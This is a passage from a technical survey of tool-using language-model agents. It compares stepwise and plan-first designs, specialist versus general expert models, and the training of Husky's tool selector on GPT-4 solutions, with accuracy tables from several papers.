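ReWOO might be more likely than Husky to detect the District of Columbia error, because its solver reads the search result itself, which may contain "D.C.", alongside a question about Texas. But ReWOO could not search again at that point.

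Kim and colleagues ran ReAct, ReWOO and Chameleon with the same 7-billion-parameter model and Husky's tools. Chameleon beat ReAct on all four sets of math questions, and ReWOO beat ReAct on two. ReWOO did worse than ReAct on all three sets of factual questions, while Chameleon was slightly ahead of ReAct on two and behind on one. Planning first, as ReWOO and Chameleon do, therefore looked more promising for math than for facts, where the best next step more often depends on what a search returns.

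### Recent comparisons

Neither ReWOO nor Chameleon revises its plan, so tests of them cannot separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect of being unable to recover. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares a stepwise system with a plan-first system that can recover. The plan-first system writes a full plan, runs it, and writes a new plan for the remaining steps only if a tool fails. Both systems had the same tools, examples and limits on retries. They were tested with four language models on five sets of questions. Four sets required searching structured databases, and the fifth combined questions from HotpotQA.

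Neither method was consistently more accurate. The stepwise system was ahead in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, by at most 9.8 percentage points, and the plan-first system in the other 11, by up to 17.2 points. The plan-first system typically used a half to a third as many input tokens, but it produced more output with three of the four models.

Otani and colleagues also made the tools harder to use well, for example by limiting the search tool to the top document instead of the top ten. In most cases the stepwise and plan-first systems lost similar amounts of accuracy, even though the stepwise system reads every result before moving on. But with Gemini 3 Flash on the HotpotQA questions, the stepwise system lost 19 points and the plan-first system lost 6.5.

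The stepwise system's problem was that it repeated itself. With the weaker search, it made the same call with the same input more than once on 66.9% of these questions, compared with 13.9% for the plan-first system. In one case, it searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, got an error and sent the same query again. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan pushes a model to change its approach. Their weaker search resembles Husky's, which also relies on a single result. Husky's rule against repeating a step may prevent such loops, if the selector follows the rule.

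These results weaken the case for Husky's design on well-defined questions like the map question. That question's two searches don't depend on each other, so a planner could write both at once and run them in parallel. But replanning after failures would not catch the District of Columbia error, because the software would not detect that a search had returned the wrong area. Otani and colleagues also expect stepwise solving to keep its advantage in exploratory tasks, where a system must find out what information exists before planning.

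Many systems now combine the two methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends planning the main stages first and then working step by step within each stage. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that in a common version of this design, nothing forces the model doing the work to follow the plan. Still, a system can often work with less guidance at each step. *M-Plan* (2026) compares its planning method with HiPlan, which gives the model a hint before every action. M-Plan succeeded more often, and in AlfWorld it used nearly 70% fewer tokens relative to its success.

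## Pairing each tool with an expert model

The choice of expert model for a tool can greatly affect a system's accuracy. Kim and colleagues tried three math experts in the same system, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, ranged from 49% to 78%. For code, a good general-purpose model did almost as well as one trained mainly for coding.

### Answering a step or writing input for a program

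Husky's math and commonsense experts answer a step directly, while its code and search experts write input for another program.

| Tool | Starting model | Trained further for Husky? | Program behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | DeepSeekCoder-7B-Instruct-v1.5 | Yes | Python 3.9 |
| Math | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | Yes | None |
| Search | Llama 2 7B | Yes | Google |
| Commonsense | A general-purpose model | No | None |

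Kim and colleagues chose the code and math models for their strength in those fields. They knew of no model that specialised in writing search queries, so they trained a general model to do it. The commonsense model, which also serves as the rewriter, is the only one whose word choice is partly random, so the same commonsense step can give different results on two runs.

Math experts and code experts fail in different ways. A math expert has to do both the reasoning and the arithmetic, and a mistake in either can't be seen from the answer alone. A code expert only has to set up the calculation. In the map question, it copies 268,597 and 71,362 from the solution history into a program, and Python does the subtraction and division exactly. Python reports syntax errors, but if the expert multiplies by 100 instead of dividing, the program runs normally and returns a wrong number.

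The software around an expert also affects what it can do. Husky puts the same import statements at the top of every program, so the code expert doesn't have to load Python's date functions, NumPy for numerical work, SymPy for solving equations and inequalities, or a SciPy function that finds the minimum of a formula. Husky also rounds decimal results to four places. This rarely matters, but a probability of 0.00002 would reach the rewriter as zero. Search is more limited, because even a perfect query returns only one short passage.

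### Swapping Husky's experts

Kim and colleagues tested how much the experts matter by replacing the code expert and then the math expert, leaving the rest of Husky unchanged. They fine-tuned every candidate for its role, so the results compare different starting models after fine-tuning. They chose test sets on which Husky often used the relevant tool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each code expert.

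| Code expert | MATH (1,000 questions) | DeepMind Mathematics | TabMWP | FinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTulu-7B | 25.6 | 54.5 | 42.6 | 6.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.4 | 57.1 | 74.5 | 20.7 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder-7B | 41.8 | 58.2 | 77.6 | 20.8 | 42.2 |

TabMWP consists of math problems about tables, while FinQA and TAT-QA are about company finances. DeepSeekCoder was best on all five sets, but Llama 3 8B, a general model, was never more than 3.1 percentage points behind. CodeTulu, another code model, was far behind both on three of the sets. An older code model can therefore be much worse than a newer general model.

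The math expert made a larger difference:

| Math expert | GSM8K | MATH (1,000 questions) | DeepMind Mathematics | MathQA | HuskyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B | 49.3 | 23.5 | 49.1 | 17.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 33.3 | 52.6 | 31.3 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 77.9 | 41.8 | 58.2 | 49.1 | 20.9 |

The map question comes from HuskyQA. Kim and colleagues write that Llama 3 8B closes about half of the gap between the general Tulu model and the math specialist. On individual question sets, it closes between 39% and 64% of the gap. DeepSeekMath was probably familiar with GSM8K, which may explain some of its lead there, but it led Llama 3 by even more on MathQA, by 17.8 points.

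A likely reason for the contrast is that the code expert's task is easier. A single step usually needs only a few lines of Python, which a good general model can write, and Python then does the part that is hard for language models. The math expert works without Python, so all of its weaknesses affect the answer.

To see what happens when a developer adds a tool and cannot tell in advance which specialist would suit it, Kim and colleagues also built a version in which the selector and all three trained experts start from Llama 3 8B. The next table compares this version with one that uses the same selector with the original experts.

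| Test | Type of question | Original experts | One base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Numerical | 79.9 | 70.6 |
| MATH | Numerical | 42.1 | 30.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | Numerical | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| MathQA | Numerical | 51.0 | 31.3 |
| TabMWP | Tabular | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| FinQA | Tabular | 20.9 | 23.2 |
| TAT-QA | Tabular | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| MultimodalQA | Tabular | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| Bamboogle | Factual | 58.4 | 56.0 |
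| HotpotQA | Factual | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| StrategyQA | Factual | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| DROP (rewritten) | Mixed | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| IIRC (rewritten) | Mixed | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| HuskyQA | Mixed | 20.9 | 17.1 |

Using one base model lowered accuracy by an average of 12.8 points on the four numerical sets, but by only 0.5 points on the other ten. Most of the loss probably comes from replacing the math expert. Replacing that expert alone lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on GSM8K and 17.8 on MathQA, close to the 9.3 and 19.8 points lost with one base model.

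The change also gave Husky a newer model for writing search queries, yet the factual scores barely moved. The drop on Bamboogle was three of its 125 questions. Either Llama 2 already wrote adequate queries, or better queries made little difference because each search returns only one passage. Kim and colleagues did not test the query expert separately.

### Experts alongside stronger models

The general models compared with Husky's experts were small and had modest mathematical ability. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated the comparison with a stronger general model. Their system, AOP, plans a solution and checks the plan before running it. It has the same four tools as Husky, but GPT-4o normally fills every role, with a different prompt for each. For example, in the code role it is prompted to write Python for large numbers, decimals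 and dates, and in the search role to write a short query for Bing.

Li and colleagues then used Qwen2-Math-7B for math and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for code. Accuracy on HuskyQA rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about five of the 292 questions. The standard error of a single score on this test is about 2.9 points, so the gain could easily be chance. By contrast, replacing Tulu with DeepSeekMath in Husky had added 6.9 points on the same questions.

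The gain was small even though the math specialist, Qwen2-Math-7B, by itself scored 66% on problems from MATH, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. HuskyQA needs only middle-school or high-school math, most of which GPT-4o could probably do already. Many of the errors must also come from planning and search, and a better math expert cannot correct those.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a selector with 8 billion parameters to choose among specialists and strong general models, including models much larger than itself. Choosing a tool in Husky also determines which expert does the work, but in ToolOrchestra several models can do the same kind of work, so the selector chooses among them using written descriptions. To produce each description, Su and colleagues had the model attempt ten randomly chosen training tasks, and another language model summarised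 how it did. According to its description, Qwen3-32B is strong in mathematics and biology but makes mistakes with exact chemical names.

The table shows how often the trained selector called each tool, averaged over three sets of test tasks.

| Tool | Type | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | Program | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | General model | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 1.3 |
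| Python | Program | 0.8 |
| Web search | Program | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Code specialist | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math specialist | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Math specialist | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General model | 0.0 |

Only about 6% of calls to models (0.3 of 4.9) went to specialists. Price is unlikely to explain this, because a 7-billion-parameter math model is cheap to run and training rewarded the selector for saving money.

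These counts show that a selector trained on results made little use of a separate math expert when it had stronger general models available. They are weaker evidence about specialists than they seem. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also served as code writers, so some of their calls were for code. Two of the three test sets, one of factual questions and one of customer-service tasks, need little advanced mathematics. The math specialists were also a generation older than GPT-5.

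### Three ways to supply the experts

These systems suggest three designs:

- **Separate experts.** Each tool has a model that suits it, as in Husky.
- **One base model with several roles.** Developers fine-tune copies of the same model, one for each role, as in the Llama 3 version of Husky.
- **One general model with tools.** The same model plans, reasons, and writes its own programs and queries. AOP comes close to this when GPT-4o plays every role, although each role still has its own prompt.

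Separate experts let a developer use the best model for each job and replace it later without retraining the others. Some recent evidence favours them. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) describes a system that combines experts in fields such as math and code one token at a time, instead of giving each a whole step. The system did better on a mixture of tasks than a single model fine-tuned directly, and it equalled or beat the experts on the tests they were best at.

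It is hard to tell which models are really experts. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with a physics model and a chemistry model that started from the same base. The ordinary version did better in every scientific field tested, and its lead was greatest in physics and chemistry. The few questions that only a specialist answered correctly were spread fairly evenly across the fields, so they did not reflect the specialist's training.

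Marjanović and colleagues also tried combining up to 23 models by routing each question to one of them, by taking a majority vote, or by having another model judge the answers. Adding models nearly always lowered the score, often below that of the best single model. Their models answered whole questions rather than separate steps, so the result is not direct evidence against Husky, but it is a reason for developers to test a specialist on the actual steps before adding it.

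Even a specialist model may be better at only part of its field. For proofs that a computer can check, *MathAdv* (2026) found that the specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 was strongest in number theory and linear algebra, while GPT-5.4, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the highest accuracy in combinatorics and functional analysis. *MathlibLemma* (2026) found a similar split. Goedel did well on basic results and much worse on abstract ones, while the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 was consistent. The paper recommends combining small specialists with large reasoning models. A single "math" action would then need more than one expert, and the selector would have to recognise the branch of mathematics.

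Using one base model avoids the search for specialists, but it doesn't necessarily save memory. Kim and colleagues retrained all the weights for each role, which produced several full-sized models. The smallest version of Husky needs five models of about 7 billion parameters each, or 35 billion in all. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the base model unchanged, so several roles could share one copy of it, provided their experts all start from the same model.

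For a system built from small models, Husky's results support the compromise of using a specialist for math and a shared base for everything else. If the system is built around a strong general model, AOP and ToolOrchestra provide little evidence that adding specialists makes the answers more accurate, so cost is the better argument for adding them.

### The case for small specialists

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, make this argument. By "small" they mean a model that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They make several points:

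- Most calls to a model within such a system are narrow and repetitive, so the model uses only a fraction of what it can do.
- Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion, measured in delay, energy and computation.
- Other software has to read the model's output, so the format must be exact. Developers can train a small model on a single format, which makes it less likely to use another by mistake.
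- Fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours of computing on graphics processors, so developers can correct or extend it overnight.

They also suggest how to convert an existing system to use small models. A developer records the calls to the large model, removes private information and groups similar calls together. The developer then fine-tunes a small model for each group, usually with 10,000 to 100,000 examples being enough, and repeats the process as new records come in. Husky's experts similarly learned from GPT-4's work.

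*Exstill* (2026), a paper about chip design, reports Belcak and colleagues' estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open systems. It also describes an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to select from more than 10,000 tools, that outperformed a 402-billion-parameter model on a test of tool use. These are strong results for narrow tasks, but the share of calls doesn't measure how difficult they are. If the remaining 30% to 60% include the hardest steps, the system's success still depends largely on the large model.

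Specialising a model can also make it smaller without making it better. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) starts with a general model that has 256 small sub-networks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. (These sub-networks are also called experts, but they are parts of one model.) It removes the half that matter least for code, which reduces the model from 35 billion parameters to 19 billion. The smaller model scored 0.896 on HumanEval+, a programming test, against 0.890 for the original, but its perplexity on general conversation, a measure of prediction error, more than doubled. This tradeoff would suit a code expert but not a commonsense expert.

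### The case against

One objection to using small expert models is that, among models of the same generation, a larger one understands language better and so does better even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can make a small model good enough, and that a system which divides problems into simple steps leaves little need for broad understanding. This reply is convincing for a step such as subtracting two areas, but less so for one such as "Find the area of Washington", which is ambiguous without the original question.

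Another objection concerns the price advantage. A provider can keep one large model busy with requests from many customers, while a specialist may stand idle for most of the day. Suppose that the small model is r times cheaper when both run at full capacity, that the large model is busy for a fraction u of the time, and that the small one is busy for a fraction v. Idle time raises the cost of each token in proportion, so the small model is cheaper overall only if

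v > u / r.

If the large model is busy 60% of the time and r is between 10 and 30, the small model must be busy at least 2% to 6% of the time. That is easy for a company with steady traffic, but not for a developer who needs a chemistry expert twice a day. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the staff who keep several models running. Belcak and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the case and call the question open.

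They also acknowledge that the industry has a head start with large models because it has already spent heavily on data centres to serve them. This explains current practice more than it justifies it, although developers do benefit from the tools and experience built up around these models.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A system with several models usually makes more calls than a single model, so a higher score may come only from the extra computation. The previous section's comparison of Husky and DeepSeekMath has this problem, since DeepSeekMath answered each question only once. A fairer test would let DeepSeekMath answer several times and take the most common answer.

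In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) examined nine studies of systems in which several models exchange messages. These systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than a single model that could take several samples or had a matching budget. In 123 comparisons, a system of several models had beaten a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single model could make several attempts. Most of this evidence concerns models that debate or vote, not experts with different tools.

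In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single model with arrangements of several copies, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. They tested four models on factual questions that take several steps. With 500 tokens, a single model averaged 39.0%, while the best arrangement, a debate, averaged 38.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one exception, scoring 60.0% by itself on one set of questions and 66.0% in two of the arrangements. With only 100 tokens, the debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela set this result aside because they considered 100 tokens too few for useful reasoning.

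They explain the general pattern with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single model can read, and M the messages that one model passes to another. Because M is made from C, it cannot contain more information about Y:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Husky's rewriter can lose information in this way, as in the Washington example. Tran and Kiela add that several models can catch up when the context is so long or confusing that a single model uses it badly.

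The theorem limits information, but it assumes that whoever reads C makes the best possible use of it. A math specialist may make better use of the same text than a general model. The copies in Tran and Kiela's experiment all had the same weights and no tools, so the experiment tests the drawbacks of passing messages without the benefits of expertise. It is a good argument against dividing a general model into roles for no reason, but it doesn't settle whether Husky should have a separate math expert.

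In other results, specialists and smaller models saved money. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that assembles a team of agents for each task from a pool of generalists and specialists. Removing the specialists lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4% and raised the total cost from $0.88 to $2.26, because the system built larger and more complicated teams to compensate. This supports having specialist roles, though not necessarily a separately trained model for each.

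*Dr. MAS* (2026) tested whether every role needs a model of the same size. Its system for answering questions with search has a verifier, a searcher and an answer writer. Using 3-billion-parameter models instead of 7-billion-parameter ones for the searcher and answer writer left performance almost unchanged, while reducing latency by 31.6% and cost by 41.8%.

### How current systems divide the work

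Choosing between general models now brings only a small gain. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared leading models on 14 benchmarks in August 2026. The best overall, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each benchmark, so choosing the best model for each benchmark would have added 2.4 points. Claude Fable 5 was enough to supply all of that gain. Choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best saved only 5% of the cost. These figures assume one choice per benchmark, and choosing for each question or step could save more.

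Small models therefore tend to support a large model rather than replace it as the math or commonsense expert. *Exstill* lists three such jobs, all narrow enough to suit a small model. A guard model checks messages and sorts them into fixed categories, a draft model proposes the next few tokens for a particular large model, and other small models make single tool calls in a fixed format.

In NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra, a small model makes the decisions and calls larger ones for help, which reverses the usual arrangement. Without suitable training, a small model can perform very badly in this role. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested a system that uses different models in different roles to carry out tasks on a phone. Moving only the central reasoning role, called the Cortex, to an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the success rate by 69.4 percentage points, to 10.0%.

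ToolOrchestra's selector is about the same size, but Su and colleagues trained it to choose tools and let it call GPT-5. It called GPT-5 an average of 6.0 times per task before training and 1.6 times afterwards.

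## Training the choice of tool on worked solutions

Husky's selector learned to choose tools by imitation. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 (the "teacher model") solve thousands of questions with tools, kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce them. The selector can pick up the teacher's skill at breaking down problems this way, but also any bad habits that did not prevent a right answer.

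### From a question to training examples

For each training question, the procedure went as follows:

1. GPT-4 read instructions, a few worked examples and the question. It wrote a step and named a tool. For math and commonsense it also wrote the output, and for code and search it wrote a program or a query.
2. After a program or a query, the software stopped GPT-4 and ran it.
3. A second prompt had GPT-4 rewrite the raw result as a sentence, which became part of the solution.
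4. GPT-4 continued from there until it marked a final answer.
5. The software compared this answer with the correct one and discarded the whole solution if they differed.
6. The software cut each remaining solution into separate examples for the selector and the experts.

The football calculation mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 used code to subtract 9 from 42, comes from one of these solutions. The question is how many yards longer Marcedes Lewis's longest touchdown was than his shortest in a game between the Dallas Cowboys and the Jaguars. The table shows how the solution divides into examples.

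| What the selector reads | What the selector should write | What the expert should write |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Search: identify the date of the game | A query asking for the date |
| The question, and step 1 with the date | Search: retrieve information about the game | A query with the teams and the date |
| The question, and steps 1 and 2 with the date and the scores | Code: calculate the difference between the two touchdowns | A program that subtracts 9 from 42 |
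| The question, and all three steps with the result | Finish: 33 | |

This solution provides four examples for the selector, two for the search expert and one for the code expert. A math step would give the math expert a worked solution to imitate. A commonsense step trains only the selector, because Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune the commonsense model.

The written rules in the selector's input would assign 42 − 9 to math, but the target in the third row is code. Examples like this train the selector to follow GPT-4's choice when it differs from the rules.

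### How many solutions survived

GPT-4 made 51,461 attempts, of which Kim and colleagues kept 35,137, or 68%.

| Question set | Type | Attempts | Kept | Share kept | Selector examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Numerical | 7,500 | 7,436 | 99% | 22,595 |
| MATH | Numerical | 7,475 | 6,338 | 85% | 21,368 |
| TabMWP | Tabular | 3,000 | 2,550 | 85% | 6,839 |
| FinQA | Tabular | 6,203 | 4,568 | 74% | 14,314 |
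| ComplexWebQuestions | Factual | 6,000 | 2,840 | 47% | 7,359 |
| MuSiQue | Factual | 6,000 | 2,777 | 46% | 9,198 |
| StrategyQA | Factual | 1,603 | 1,279 | 80% | 4,743 |
| DROP (rewritten) | Mixed | 6,330 | 2,932 | 46% | 9,347 |
| IIRC (rewritten) | Mixed | 6,000 | 3,067 | 51% | 9,265 |
| HuskyQA | Mixed | 1,350 | 1,350 | 100% | 6,302 |
| **Total** | | **51,461** | **35,137** | **68%** | **111,330** |

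Discarding failed attempts changed the balance of the training data. Numerical questions made up 29% of the attempts but 39% of the kept solutions, while factual questions fell from 26% to 20%. The kept factual solutions probably also overrepresent easy searches, since each search returned only one short passage and GPT-4 was more likely to succeed when that was enough.

The perfect score on HuskyQA is suspicious, because GPT-4 failed on about half of the DROP and IIRC questions with the same tools. Kim and colleagues don't explain the score, but the most likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote the training questions and there were no independent answers to check against. The answers were labelled automatically, and people checked only the test questions. Those checks reduced the test set by 35%, from 450 questions to 292. If the training questions were of similar quality, more than 450 of the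 1,350 solutions may answer a flawed question or give a wrong answer.

The kept solutions also supplied about 44,000 examples for the code expert, 30,000 for the math expert and 22,000 for the search expert, or about 96,000 steps in total. Adding a finish example from each of the 35,137 solutions would have given the selector more than 131,000 examples. Its published total is 111,330, which probably leaves out most of the finish examples.

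### What fine-tuning rewards

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the selector and the three experts separately, with the same main settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights trained | All |
| Passes through the examples | 3 |
| Examples per update | 32 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶, after a warm-up over the first 3% of training |
| Weight decay | 0.01 |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens |
| Hardware | Two A100 graphics processors, or four for models based on Llama 3 |

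For the selector, this comes to roughly 10,400 updates. Each one makes the targets in a batch of examples more probable. If a target consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, its contribution to the training error is

−Σ log p(yⱼ | input, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁).

The first token names the tool, and the rest spell out the step. The choice of tool is therefore one of perhaps a dozen terms in the training loss, which penalizes a low probability on the solution's tool no more than an equally low probability on any other word in the step.

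This error is smallest when the selector matches the teacher's proportions. Suppose that GPT-4's solutions use code for a share q of some kind of step and math for the rest. If the selector gives code a probability of p, its average error on the tool is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. In use, Husky's selector always writes the most probable token. A 60–40 split in the examples can therefore become a fixed preference for code, whether or not code is the better tool.

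### Why a right answer is weak evidence about the tools

Checking the final answers does favour tools that work, but only slightly. Suppose that GPT-4 uses math for 80% of some kind of step and reaches the right answer 70% of the time, and that it uses code for the other 20% and is right 90% of the time. Among the kept solutions, the share that use math is

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 76%.

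A selector trained on these solutions would choose math every time, even though code is more reliable. For it to choose code, code would have to succeed more than four times as often as math, which is impossible when math succeeds 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning can do better because the model tries different tools itself.

The check also lets through solutions that reached the right answer by luck. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so a solution with faulty reasoning still has a good chance of passing. If faulty solutions are equally likely to end in the right answer and the wrong one, then about as many passed the check as the 324 that failed it. That would be about a quarter of the 1,279 solutions kept.

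Needless steps pass even more easily. If GPT-4 searches for a fact it could have given correctly without searching, and the search returns the same fact, the final answer is still right. The procedure never compares a solution with a shorter one, so the selector can learn to overuse tools.

### How often GPT-4 had a real choice

GPT-4 could choose among all four tools only on mixed questions, which supply 24,914 (22.4%) of the selector's examples. For each pair of tools, the table shows how many examples come from questions where GPT-4 could have used either one.

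| Choice | Types of question | Share of selector examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code or math | Numerical, mixed | 61.9% |
| Code or commonsense | Tabular, factual, mixed | 60.5% |
| Code or search | Factual, mixed | 41.5% |
| Search or commonsense | Factual, mixed | 41.5% |
| Search or math | Mixed | 22.4% |
| Math or commonsense | Mixed | 22.4% |

The selector's instructions describe all four tools for every question, but the numerical examples never use search. The selector may therefore learn that math questions don't need searches, even though GPT-4 couldn't search in those examples. This could cause errors on questions like the map question, which reads like a school math problem with two of the numbers missing. Only the mixed examples teach the selector to look up missing numbers in such a problem, and a quarter of those examples come from HuskyQA's apparently unchecked solutions.

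The earlier comparison of the shared selector with selectors trained on one type of question doesn't settle whether this is a problem. It covered numerical, tabular and factual questions but no mixed ones, so a selector could do well by recognising the type of question and using the tools that usually go with it.

The amount of training data may partly explain the shared selector's one large gain, on MultimodalQA. The tabular selector was trained on only about 21,000 examples, and adding the factual examples may have helped because MultimodalQA's questions combine text with tables. The numerical selector already had about 44,000 examples, and adding about 67,000 from other types made almost no difference on math questions.

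### Other ways to collect examples

Toolformer and Lumos, both described earlier, got their training examples differently. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) presents a fourth method, which fine-tunes models to answer factual questions with one tool, Google search.

| System | Source of the tool choices | Check on the examples | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | GPT-4 | Right final answer | 111,330 steps |
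| FireAct | GPT-4 | Right final answer | 500 solutions in the basic version |
| Lumos | GPT-4, converting existing solutions | Valid format, results and length | 55,382 planning examples and 55,499 action examples |
| Toolformer | The model being trained | Each call helps predict the next words | Up to about 207,000 texts for one tool |

Toolformer's check is the only one of the four that tests whether an individual call was worth making. Its measure of prediction error counts only the five tokens after the call, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.2. In a sentence about the Nile, a call asking for the river's length lowered the error by 2.08. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", dividing 85 by 23 raised it by 0.02, so the filter removed the call. The measure is imperfect, since a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" lowered the error by 0.92 even though it returned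 an irrelevant passage about a song.

Few calls pass such a test. Schick and colleagues processed more than a million documents to get a few thousand useful calculator calls. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 reduced the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

The resulting model partly learned when to call a tool. On T-REx, a test of filling in missing facts, it called one for 40.3% of the examples when it always chose the most likely next token. It got 44.3% right on the examples it answered without a tool, compared with 34.9% across the whole test when it had no tools, so it tended to skip calls where its own knowledge was better. When Schick and colleagues made calls easier to trigger, the model used a tool on almost every example and lost this selectivity. Its overall accuracy still rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, so it had previously been too cautious about calling tools.

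Yin and colleagues trained Lumos on solutions that came with existing question sets, using GPT-4 only to convert them into Lumos's subgoals and actions. They chose this method because GPT-4 did poorly on some tasks. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it got only about 20% of the steps right. Starting from known solutions also avoids a problem with Husky's procedure, which discarded half of the hard questions.

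The drawback of tidy solutions is that they contain no failed steps, so a model trained only on them has no example of what to do when a search fails. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that Lumos cannot diagnose its mistakes and plan again, and their training data may be part of the reason. For Husky, GPT-4 ran real searches that sometimes failed, so the kept solutions can include examples of recovery.

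They also tested whether one model should learn both to plan and to choose actions. Using a separately trained model for each task gave 65.7% on StrategyQA and 45.9% on HotpotQA, while one model trained to do both got 62.3% and 39.6%. Husky's selector is between these two designs, since it plans and chooses the tool but does not write the tool's input.

### What imitation does well

Fine-tuning on even a small number of worked solutions can greatly improve a weak model. Chen and colleagues compared models that saw a few examples in their prompts with the same models fine-tuned on 500 of GPT-4's solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA.

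| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 (the teacher) | 42.0 | |

Fine-tuning also cut GPT-3.5's time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7, because the prompt no longer needed worked examples. None of the fine-tuned models outperformed the teacher model.

The number of examples matters. The Llama models could not learn the format from 100 or 200 solutions, whereas GPT-3.5 scored about 35% after 100. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the method with ChatGPT's successful solutions instead of GPT-4's. Fine-tuning on 162 solutions scored four to five percentage points below prompting on HotpotQA, but fine-tuning on 283 scored five to six points above it on StrategyQA. A method that used the model's uncertainty, with 500 examples for calibration and no fine-tuning, outperformed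 both prompting and fine-tuning on the two tests.

These experiments used models far weaker than today's, so the scores are out of date. The difficulty of learning when not to use a tool depends less on the model, because it comes from what is missing from the examples.

### Learning when to leave a tool alone

If every training example contains a search, a model has little chance to learn that some questions don't need one. Chen and colleagues therefore added solutions in which GPT-4 reasoned to the answer without searching. They tested this by training GPT-3.5 on a mixture of HotpotQA, StrategyQA and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

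| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | Bamboogle | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 22.4 | 48.0 | 7.2 | 68.6 |
| Prompted to use search | 31.4 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 58.6 |
| Fine-tuned on search solutions | 39.2 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of solution | 39.6 | 72.9 | 50.4 | 65.8 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 did worse when fine-tuned only on search solutions than when prompted to search, but adding solutions without searches to the training data raised its accuracy by 17.4 points. On MMLU, both fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model answering directly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the MMLU questions may be too easy to need reasoning and tools, or that the model may have memorised some of the answers.

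The gain on StrategyQA may have come from better reasoning rather than better choices of tool. Another experiment on HotpotQA comes closer to measuring the choice. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned only on search solutions scored 39.4%. Adding solutions without searches raised this to 41.0% and lowered the average number of rounds from 3.2 to 2.7. Choosing a method at random for each question would have scored 32.4%, and choosing a method that worked whenever there was one would have scored 52.0%.

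The model that chose among tools scored 1.6 points higher, or eight questions out of 500, than a model trained only on search solutions. A perfect choice of tool would have gained 12.6 points. Chen and colleagues cite their model's lead over random choice as a sign that its selection is not trivial, but the search-only model also beats random choice easily. They conclude that knowing when to use a tool is "still far from being solved".

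### Mistakes that the examples leave out

A model trained by imitation also has to work from a solution history that it partly wrote. During training, Husky's selector read only histories that had led to answers counted as correct, with sentences written by GPT-4. In use, it reads sentences written by a smaller model, and some of them are false.

Training on worked solutions can prepare a model for obvious errors in tool results. Chen and colleagues replaced half of the search results with results from unrelated searches. The accuracy of prompted GPT-3.5 fell from 31.4% to 22.6%, but that of a version fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions fell only from 39.2% to 37.2%. They suggest this is because GPT-4's solutions included bad searches and successful responses to them.

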